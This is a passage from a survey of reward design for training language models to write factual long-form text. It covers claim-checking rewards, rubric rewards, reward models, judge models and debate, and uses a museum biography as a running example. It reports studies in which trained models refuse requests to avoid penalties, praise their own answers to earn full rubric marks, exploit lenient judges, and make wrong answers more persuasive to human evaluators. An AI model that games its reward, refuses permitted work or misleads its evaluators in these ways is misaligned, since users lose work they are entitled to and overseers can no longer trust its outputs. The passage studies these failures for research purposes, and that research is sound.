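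A stricter reward gives credit only if every claim in the response has support. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used one to train two small models on short and long questions together. On short questions, the model scored 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. A long answer scored 1 if a judge found support for every claim and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for thin content and 0.2 for faults such as garbled text. For some long questions the model could read the source document, while for others only the judge could.

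The table shows Qwen3-4B before and after training.

| Test | Responses with no unsupported claim (%) | Claims per response |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 47.1 → 79.4 | 8.5 → 4.2 |
| Biographies from memory | 5.0 → 44.2 | 16.6 → 8.0 |
| LongFact | 38.0 → 73.0 | 22.6 → 14.7 |

The model made far fewer unsupported claims, but it also said much less. A refusal contains no claims, so it counts as correct. The researchers found by inspection that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the biography requests, so refusals may account for about 30 of the 44 points. On short factual questions, the models also learned to stop giving wrong answers well before they learned to give more right ones.

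The researchers tried two other ways to make the responses fuller. Rewarding the model when a judge found its response more informative than the starting model's did not raise the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims did raise it, but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests. The learned caution was also fragile. In a separate run, where only half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, the model never declined one when tested without that instruction.

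The same study examined whether the judge should also check the model's written reasoning. Checking every claim in the reasoning took a lot of compute. It helped on questions about a supplied document but hurt on LongFact, perhaps because the judge marked tentative ideas as errors even when the model later corrected them. For the main results, the model summarised its reasoning and the judge checked the summary. For Qwen3-4B, this made little difference compared with ignoring the reasoning. The model scored 79.4% with the summary check and 82.4% without it on the document questions, and 73.0% and 74.7% respectively on LongFact.

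### Paying for what a response should contain

Counting claims gives a fact about valves the same weight as a fact about Pell. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, instead gives each question its own rubric of information that a good response should include. Two leading models each draft a rubric, using a source document if there is one, and a third merges the drafts and labels each point as required or optional.

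While any required point is missing, the coverage score is

C = 0.8 × (required points covered / required points)

Once the response covers them all, the score becomes

C = 0.8 + 0.2 × (optional points covered / optional points)

The combined reward is

0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1B

G is 1 if the response contains no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise, and B is again 1 if a judge prefers it to the starting model's response.

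Suppose the Garside rubric requires the two dates, the patent and Pell's part in the design. The original draft covers three of the four points, so C is 0.6, but it contains unsupported sentences and scores only 0.24 before the preference term. The draft about valves covers one point and scores 0.58. The draft that credits Pell covers all four and scores 0.82. More facts about valves would not raise G or C.

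The paper calls this a soft combination, but an unsupported sentence still carries a large penalty. A response that contains one can earn at most 0.5, and a fully supported response earns at least 0.5. Coverage therefore mostly affects the ranking among fully supported responses, or among responses with unsupported sentences. If every response in a GRPO group contains an unsupported sentence, the fuller ones still earn more, and ten unsupported sentences bring the same penalty as one.

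The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The first two columns of figures are averages over four tests of factual writing. Coverage is the rubric score as a percentage, and the last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's creative writing to a fixed competitor's.

| Reward | Fully supported (%) | Coverage (%) | Factual sentences | Creative writing preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21 | 46 | 16.0 | 21 |
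| Support only | 41 | 33 | 11.7 | 11 |
| Support, detail and preference | 31 | 42 | 19.9 | 21 |
| Support, coverage and preference | 27 | 50 | 24.9 | 29 |
| Coverage only | 10 | 55 | 36.0 | 38 |

The combined reward slightly improved both support and coverage. The gains were larger on an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where fully supported responses rose from 21% to 38% and coverage from 36% to 46%. Rewarding support alone cut that model's coverage to 16%. In early runs the model learned within a few steps to write very short responses, so the researchers had to add a penalty for them.

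Training with the combined reward worsened results on the task closest to the museum's, even though the averages improved. When Qwen3-4B wrote biographies from memory, about 10% were fully supported before training and none were afterward. The improvement came mainly from questions with a supplied document. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor biography results to missing knowledge, which their training was not designed to add.

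A judge that has the full source can penalise omissions as well as fabrications. *KuaFu* (Hui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a Tencent system that answers questions about users' long activity histories. The reward adds a bonus for completeness and subtracts a penalty for each of four kinds of error, including fabrication and omission. The share of answers containing a fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, while the share that were complete stayed almost the same, at 91.5%.

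### How well the automatic marks match people's

People agree fairly well on whether evidence supports a claim. Pairs of Min and colleagues' freelancers gave the same label to 88–96% of claims, depending on the system. For Song and colleagues, three annotators all agreed on 82% of a sample of 50, with a κ of 0.73. (κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.)

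The best automatic versions of FActScore came within two percentage points of the human score for each system. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out over hundreds of biographies, so this result is better evidence that the method can rank systems than that it can supply a training reward. GRPO compares only a few responses to one prompt, and a couple of misjudged claims can reverse their order. The version that judged single claims best gave less accurate overall scores, because most of its mistakes were wrong acceptances.

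In the most informative check, by Amatya and colleagues, two of the team labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's marks. They agreed on 78% (κ = 0.50), and VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84% (κ = 0.65). On claims where the two people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on these marks would therefore seldom favour a bad claim, but it would often penalise a good one. I expect this would push a model towards well-documented subjects and away from people like Garside.

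The choice of evidence affects the results even more. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the subject's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. The choice of judge also affects the results. Wang and colleagues scored the same biographies from one trained DeepSeek model with two judges, and one rated 16% of them fully supported while the other rated 41% fully supported.

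### What the marks leave open

The evidence seldom contradicts a claim marked "unsupported". In Song and colleagues' sample of 320 claims, the search results supported 55%, contradicted fewer than 3%, and left the rest undecided. VeriScore counts the undecided claims as unsupported. The claims about the apprenticeship and the quarrel therefore get the same score, so the model cannot learn from the reward which one is true.

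The source can also be wrong or contradict itself. FActScore assumes that its source doesn't contradict itself, and Min and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because it is fairly consistent. They still found an article on a film producer in which a table listed one award for a film but the text mentioned several. A model that repeated the text would be marked right or wrong depending on which passage the checker retrieved.

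Splitting a text into claims rarely changes its meaning. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 claims by hand and found that one misstated the original and 13 could not be understood alone. Deciding how finely to split is harder. SAFE turned one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place", so one fact can count four times. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) notes that splitting has no natural end, since a claim about a ban in California also contains the claim that California exists. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), on a medical model, reduces this repeated counting by grouping claims that repeat each other and weighting one from each group by its importance to the response.

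Some statements lose their meaning when split. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. The statement is about how its parts are connected, and a search may find evidence for each part but none for the connection.

Checking claims one by one also misses false impressions that true claims create together. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit writing that contains deliberate or implicit deception. They also show a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces MontageLie, a test made of texts in which every claim matches the source but the combination misleads. Splitting a statement in a way that preserves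 its truth may not preserve what it implies (*SoK*, 2026), so more rigorous logic would not solve this problem.

A rubric can catch the omission of Pell from the Garside biography, but only if its wording is precise. If it required only a mention of her, the model could write that Garside patented the valve in 1904 and that one of his letters mentions his assistant, Agnes Pell. Both claims are true and the answer meets the rubric, but the visitor would still conclude that Garside designed the valve.

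## Reward models and rubrics as the source of reward

Checking every claim in a draft is slow and does not measure whether the draft is clear or gives good advice. Developers can instead train a reward model to predict which drafts people prefer, or have a judge model mark each draft against a rubric.

### Fitting a reward model to people's choices

A reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single score instead of the next token. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a record of which one a rater preferred. The usual way to turn scores into predicted choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

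P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model scores one biography of Garside at 1.5 and another at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 73%. The training loss is −ln P, where P is the predicted chance of the choice the rater made. It is 0.31 if the rater chose the first biography and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. Training adjusts the scores to lower this loss, and choices with a low predicted chance change the scores most.

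If a share p of raters prefer A, the best-fitting difference between the scores is ln(p/(1 − p)). This formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the scores only when raters notice a falsehood and mind it. Suppose two drafts differ only in that one includes the invented quarrel with the chairman, and 70% of raters who don't know it is invented prefer that livelier draft. It then scores 0.85 higher. If one rater in ten spots the invention and rejects it, the preference falls to 63%, but the livelier draft still scores 0.53 higher. About 29% of raters would have to spot and reject the invention before the two drafts scored the same.

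### Marking a list of criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, introduced a reward that depends on written criteria for each prompt. Physicians had already written such criteria for HealthBench, a test of health advice, and Gunjal and colleagues used the same idea for training. A judge model sets cⱼ to 1 if the response meets criterion j and to 0 if it doesn't. With a weight wⱼ for each criterion, the reward is the weighted average

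r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

The rubric below is invented for the museum, but it uses the same weights they did: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The plain draft is accurate but dull. The lively draft notes one gap in the records and fills another with the quarrel.

| Criterion | Weight | Original draft | Plain draft | Lively draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
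| Gives 1893 and 1911 as the years Garside joined and left | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Says that Garside credited the valve's design to Agnes Pell | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids claims about his life that the folder does not support | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions the 1904 patent | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Admits that the folder is silent about his early life | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Is a pleasure to read | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
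| Reward | | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The lively draft wins because it gains 1.0 for candour and style together and loses only 0.9 for invention. The judge also needs the folder in order to mark the criterion on unsupported claims.

Experts can write the criteria, but Gunjal and colleagues mostly had language models write 7 to 20 for each question, using a reference answer. (SCOPE's self-written rubrics and the factual coverage rubrics were also based on outside text.) They trained a seven-billion-parameter model and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The model scored 23.9% when the training judge rated each response out of 10, and 31.7% when that judge also saw a reference answer. Rubrics written from reference answers raised the score to 35.9%, about the same as physicians' rubrics (34.8%), while rubrics written without them gave 32.0%. In these rubric runs, the judge read the whole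 list of criteria and gave one overall score instead of a weighted average.

In a separate comparison, the score was 37.2% with or without the pitfall criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at anticipating the errors a response will make. HealthBench may also be poor at detecting the benefit of these criteria, since about 76% of its weight rewards a response for including something (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

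### Comparing drafts in pairs and changing the criteria

With a fixed rubric, the reward can keep rising after the writing has stopped improving. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues observed this in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) when they trained a four-billion-parameter model to write fiction. To address it, they compare drafts in pairs and add a new criterion every 100 steps.

The policy writes eight drafts for each prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of drafts on one criterion at a time, such as plot. A draft's reward on that criterion is the fraction of its seven comparisons it wins. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. If there are two older criteria, and a draft wins five of seven comparisons on the newest criterion, three on one older criterion and four on the other, its total reward is 0.5 × 5/7 + 0.25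 × 3/7 + 0.25 × 4/7, or about 0.61.

The researchers chose 100 steps based on runs in which they trained models on a single criterion. Scores on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

Models trained on a fixed rubric stopped improving within a few hundred steps, while the new method, which compares drafts in pairs and changes the criteria, was still improving after 1,000. On one fiction test, its stories beat the untrained model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the fixed rubric. Most of that gain came from comparing drafts in pairs, which reached 69.6% without changing the criteria. Changing the criteria without comparing pairs reached only 55.7%. Three professional annotators preferred the full method's stories to the untrained model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

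On HealthBench, the changing criteria mattered more than pairwise comparison. They improved the score by 13.4% without pairwise comparison and 14.6% with it, while the fixed rubric improved it by 8.3%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to judge one response at a time.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) varies the target more simply, by hiding some of the criteria during training. When Motwani and colleagues dropped criteria at random, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on the same fiction test but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training starts.

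### Keeping different failures apart

A single score also doesn't show what went wrong or where. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, addressed both problems while training a model to write interactive web applications. Their reward gives an application 0 if its format or code is invalid, 0.1 if it would fail when run, and otherwise between 0.2 and 1.0, depending on how well it meets the rubric.

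The model passed 26.85% of the test tasks before reinforcement learning. Training with an all-or-nothing reward, given only when the output met every criterion, brought this to 27.00%, while training with the graded reward brought it to 33.00%. The all-or-nothing reward gives 0 both to output that crashes and to output that is missing a button, so GRPO often has no difference in reward to learn from.

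The judge also identifies the code responsible for each fault. If the application scored below its group's average, training gives that code's tokens three times the usual weight. If it scored above average, the faulty code keeps its usual weight and the unaffected code gets 1.2 times as much. This raised the pass rate to 41.25%. When faulty code was penalised even in above-average applications, the pass rate was only 37.00%.

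For the biography, this would partly solve the problem that every sentence in a draft shares the same advantage. If the draft with the quarrel scored below average, training would push hardest against the sentence about the quarrel. If the draft scored above average, training would still make that sentence more likely, but less so than the rest. The judge would also have to recognise that the quarrel was invented, which is much harder than finding a button with no code behind it. Jin and colleagues did not test the method on prose.

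### Extracting checkable content from a model's text

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, need no judge during training. Beforehand, GPT-4o-mini writes reference responses to each prompt, lists the key points that a response must cover, and picks out keywords for each point. It also writes small programs that check features of style such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of a style score and a content score. For each key point, the content score is

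(length of the longest keyword sequence shared in order) / (length of the longer keyword list)

If the reference has the keywords "1893", "patent", "Agnes Pell" and "1911", in that order, a draft that leaves out only "Agnes Pell" scores 3/4. A draft that lists all four keywords twice scores only 4/8, because the repetition lengthens its keyword list. When Jiang and colleagues counted only the share of keywords present, the model learned to write very long responses that included as many as possible. It averaged 17.8 over five open-ended tests, compared with 31.1 with the full method.

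On the same tests, a three-billion-parameter model averaged 28.8 when trained with a reward model and 28.3 with a rubric judge. The keyword method also added less time to each training step, 0.7% compared with 8.3% for the reward model.

However, the reference may contain inventions because another model wrote it. If GPT-4o-mini had included the quarrel in the reference, a draft could earn credit for the word "chairman". Matching keywords also does little to check what a sentence claims. "Agnes Pell designed the valve" and "Agnes Pell typed the patent application" make different claims, but both contain her name. The five tests measure preference and instruction-following, so they would not reveal either problem.

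### Is judging easier than writing?

Using a model as a judge to improve its own writing relies on the idea that judging is easier than producing. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having a model write N drafts and pick the best by comparing them in pairs. They define the gap between judging and writing as

(average quality of the chosen draft) − (average quality of a single draft)

When GPT-5.2 judged quality, the gap for fiction was positive even at N = 2. It grew with N and was larger for an eight-billion-parameter model than for a four-billion-parameter one. This is good evidence for fiction, where most of what a judge needs is in the story itself.

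In a biography, by contrast, the model might write three drafts that each explain Garside's resignation differently, by a quarrel, pneumonia or a dispute over his pension. A copy of the model without further evidence can choose the most plausible explanation, but the model wrote all three because they were plausible. If the copy's preference is unrelated to the truth, its choice is right no more often than a random one, and the gap for truth is zero.

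The gap may not be zero for some facts. A model may recognise a date that it failed to recall, and disagreement between its drafts can reveal that it is guessing, as in the safeguard Kalai and colleagues tested. In Garside's case, comparing drafts could support leaving the reason out but could not establish what it was. Motwani and colleagues did not measure the gap for factual recall, so its size there is unknown.

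Garside's letter makes judging easier than writing, because the judge can spot that the biography omits Pell even if the judge could not write a better one.

### Higher scores and worse answers

The most direct evidence on factual accuracy comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with reward from a strong judge that used a rubric for each question. Three leading models then compared its responses with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The responses also became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

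In a sample of Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to including something, and only 8.6% to being correct or avoiding a fault. A rubric can list the facts a response should mention but not every possible falsehood. The museum's rubric puts about 20% of its weight on avoiding unsupported claims, which is unusually high, and the lively draft still wins. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the balance would help, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

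#### Length and the weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines whether length is the real problem. Training a four-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics made its answers four times as long. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

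The researchers had a judge model score each version for coverage on HealthBench's detailed criteria, and for appropriateness on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
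| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers barely helped. The larger problem was that, with a weighted sum, an answer can miss an important criterion and make up the points on easy ones. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

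Their remedy, ProRubric, puts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer does something such as delay urgent care. The museum could group the two dates with the criterion on unsupported claims, the patent with Pell, and candour with style. The lively draft would then lose credit for the first group and score 0.59, while the plain draft would lose credit only for the last and score 0.78.

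This recovers only part of the loss, because the groups' scores are still added together, so including more material can still raise the reward. Every version trained with these rewards still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. Training the same model to imitate ready-made answers, with no rubric reward, raised its appropriateness score to 66.3.

#### Self-praise

A response can also earn credit by claiming to meet the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a model that first imitated a teacher's complete answers and then trained on rubric scores for science questions. In one response, the model wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, contained the full derivation and met the rubric. The judge gave it full marks, although the derivation was missing. Another model's response to the same question gave actual formulas but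 scored 0.648.

By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first model's responses for this sort of language. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

Changing the training before reinforcement learning prevented most of the problem. The student instead wrote its own responses, and a teacher that could see the rubric supplied probabilities for each next token. After the same reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of responses, and stricter marking lowered the average score only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first model learned the habit from its teacher, which had instructions to maximise the rubric score.

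*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes similar self-praise in a model trained to predict how software will respond to an agent's actions. The team based a tenth of the reward on program checks, required exact matches where the right output was fixed, and hid the model's reasoning from the judge. They do not report how much each step helped. The museum could at least tell its judge to ignore the covering note's claim that the model is confident of every date.

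#### Lenient marking

Some of the inflation comes from judges marking criteria as met when they are not. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met, and measured the share that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

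In 36% of the wrong acceptances, the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements. This could be a problem for ProRubric, which asks the judge for a single verdict on a whole group. A lenient judge might overlook the quarrel and pass the museum's first group because both dates are right.

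## Judges that accept plausible errors, and ways to make them check

A lenient judge can inflate scores and also make the model worse, because training rewards whatever the judge accepts. This effect is easiest to measure on questions with an answer key that the judge never sees. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou trained models on their own verdicts and used a hidden key to test what they had learned.

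### The hidden answer key

Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, then judged them without an answer key. Where it accepted one answer and rejected another, it was trained to make the accepted one more likely, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), an algorithm that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. After two rounds, Zhou checked the model's answers to 1,319 new problems against the official solutions.

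During training, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou ran the same training with the answer key as the reward, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts. Longer answers don't explain the inflation, because the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training than before.

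The size of the gap follows from the judge's two kinds of error. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and m its false-negative rate (the share of right answers it rejects). The judge passes the right answers it does not reject and the wrong answers it accepts:

pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a)f − am

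Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was 0.036. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51, so the judge was already poor. Training left a almost unchanged and raised f, to 0.906 in one run. After training, the gap averaged 0.74 over three runs.

Since f cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a, which leaves little room for inflation when a model is usually right. Zhou deliberately held accuracy low by making the model answer without extended reasoning. When the models could reason at length, they got 76–88% of the problems right, and the gap was only 0.09–0.13. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the model answered truthfully 89% of the time, and the judge was slightly too strict.

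The gap can be small even when the judge is careless. In one high-accuracy run, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were few of them. Biographies of obscure people are closer to the low-accuracy setting, because small models writing from memory usually include unsupported claims.

The inflation does not always occur, even at low accuracy. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the judge's pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

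### Why a panel did not help

A panel of judges from different developers might be harder to fool than a single judge, but in Zhou's test the panel still accepted more wrong answers after training. Zhou had Qwen, Llama and Gemma models mark the same answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. In the mildest of three runs, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. Across the three runs, the average after training was 65%.

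In that mildest run, the three judges separately accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers after training. If their mistakes had been independent, the panel would have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%. It accepted eight points more because the judges shared some mistakes. So most of the failure came from each judge being easy to fool, and the panel was barely stricter than the Llama judge alone.

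Zhou's explanation is that all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, and training makes wrong answers look more plausible. If an answer is plausible enough to convince all three, no voting rule can reject it. After training, the panel unanimously accepted 255 answers on problems where it had not unanimously accepted the earlier answer. On 117 of those problems, none of the judges had accepted the earlier answer.

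Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. Acceptance by a larger Qwen judge that took no part in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou then told the judge to solve each problem itself and reject the model's answer if uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Its false-positive rate fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before any comparison and accept the model's answer only if the two matched. The judge could still see the model's answer while doing this.

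If the judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. It cannot do that more often than it makes mistakes at all, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

The judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit is 7%. The judge that was only told to recompute had a rate of 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so it must have relied on the answer it was shown.

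The 1.2% comes from a sample of 128 problems and amounts to about one wrong answer, but hiding the model's answer from the judge gave nearly the same rate on all 1,319 problems. A more important limitation is that the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the model it was judging could not reason at length and solved 20%. Developers supervising their strongest model have no judge that is so much more capable than the model. The judges may also have had different token limits. The scoring judge could write at most 256 tokens, whereas the judge that solved problems first in the Gemma experiment could write 2,048.

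A judge that can't do a task doesn't benefit from trying it first. Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs for programming problems. Making the judge commit to its own solution first cut the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

When the training reward came from a judge that solved the problem without seeing the answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This better reward prevented score inflation in these short runs, but the model's accuracy did not improve.

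### Committing first when answers need not match

Two good biographies of Garside could have almost no sentences in common, so a judge cannot check one by writing its own and requiring a match. Zhou leaves open-ended writing to future work, and suggests that the judge might commit to a rubric or to tests that a program can run.

For the museum, the judge could read the folder before the draft and write down what the folder establishes: Garside joined in 1893, he left in 1911 for reasons not recorded, the patent is in his name, and he credited the design to Agnes Pell. A draft would pass if it contradicted none of these notes, filled in nothing they list as unrecorded, and left out nothing that would change a reader's view of who designed the valve. Style, order and emphasis could vary. SCOPE's judge already does part of this when it writes a rubric from a source article.

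The comparison would still need judgement. "After a quarrel with the chairman" clearly conflicts with "reasons not recorded", but it is harder to decide whether the sentence about the patent misleads. The limit on false positives also depends on the judge and the writer making different mistakes. Without the folder, a judge that is a copy of the writer's model might write down the same invented quarrel, and the match would then count as confirmation. Making the judge commit first therefore helps most when it has evidence or is willing to write "unknown".

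### How preference training affected human judges

People can also become worse at spotting a model's errors as its training goes on. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people assess answers that small models gave before and after preference training. In a reading task, 35 evaluators saw the model's choice and argument and had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests for it.

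In the reading task, the reward came from a model trained either on people's verdicts on similar arguments or on general chat preferences. In the programming task, the reward depended on the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated the tests students tended to write.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people accepted | All answers that people misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
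| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, people approved of 6 to 14 percentage points more answers, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Lack of effort doesn't explain the increase, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the students' tests but failed harder ones. Wen and colleagues calculated the first column only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its wrong answers to the same questions had become more persuasive.

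Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute that the study used ordinary preference training. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that in the reading task the reward model never received the passage and the model in training received only its opening. GPT-4o judged that 86–89% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. Both models therefore usually lacked the information to identify the right answer, and the reward could depend on little except how convincing the argument sounded.

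They then repeated the training with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose above 70%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. They tested only the reading task with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen's team replied that many developers shorten their inputs, and people with limited time cannot check long sources either.

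The criticism undermines the claim that standard preference training teaches models to mislead people. The experiment is still informative about writing that can't be checked against a known answer, because its flaws reproduce that situation. Wen's reading model is in much the same position as a model that lacks the information to explain why Garside resigned and is scored by a reward model that cannot check the explanation.

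### Errors that people miss with the evidence in front of them

Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, studied errors that people miss even when they can see the evidence. They showed five volunteers each claim with the image it described, and gave them 20 seconds to decide whether the two agreed. They call a false claim an obvious hallucination if at least four of the five judged it correctly, and an elusive one if at most two did, or if three did but the typical response took more than 12 seconds. For example, calling a cloudy sky "clear and cloudless" is an obvious hallucination, while calling a boat "wooden" when the picture doesn't show what it is made of is an elusive one.

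Their training method, DAPO-V, penalises a wrong answer more when people find the error harder to catch. If h is the share of people who judged the claim correctly, the reward is

1 for a right answer, and −k(1 − h) for a wrong one

The program raises k when the model makes too many elusive errors and lowers it when the model makes few. Suppose k is 1 and half of a group's answers are right. If everyone catches the errors, right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, so each answer is 0.5 from the average. If only one person in five catches them, wrong answers earn −0.8, and each answer is 0.9 from the average. GRPO normally divides these distances by the standard deviation, which would turn both into 1 and cancel the extra penalty, so Pang and colleagues leave the division out.

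In three models, the method raised accuracy on elusive questions by 6 to 10 percentage points over DAPO, a variant of GRPO that rewarded only correctness. Ten people then looked for errors in one model's image descriptions without knowing which version had written them.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on obvious questions | Accuracy on elusive questions | Erroneous descriptions that people caught |
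|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4% | 32.7% | 70.0% |
| Rewarded for correctness (DAPO) | 80.6% | 56.8% | 60.0% |
| Extra penalty for elusive errors (DAPO-V) | 82.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% |

Rewarding correctness made the model more accurate but its remaining errors harder to see. DAPO removed more than half of the errors on obvious questions but only about a third of those on elusive ones, so a larger share of the remaining errors were subtle. This can happen even if the model has not learned to persuade anyone. Readers who have seen a model improve may trust it more even though its remaining errors are harder to catch.

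The method still needs a correct answer for every training question, and the human test was small. But the weighting could help someone who can afford to check only some claims. The museum could pay to check a sample of drafts against the registers in Salford, and penalise an invented apprenticeship more heavily than a wrong joining date, which the curator would catch anyway.

### Debate

A judge may also do better if someone argues against the writer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending it.

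Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as research on mirror life. Their human experiments had 507 participants in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true and a false statement in three short turns each. Among people who judged alone, the share who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

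The improvement is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The people who read debates started below chance, so random guessing afterwards would have raised their accuracy to 50%, and they reached only 57.6%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

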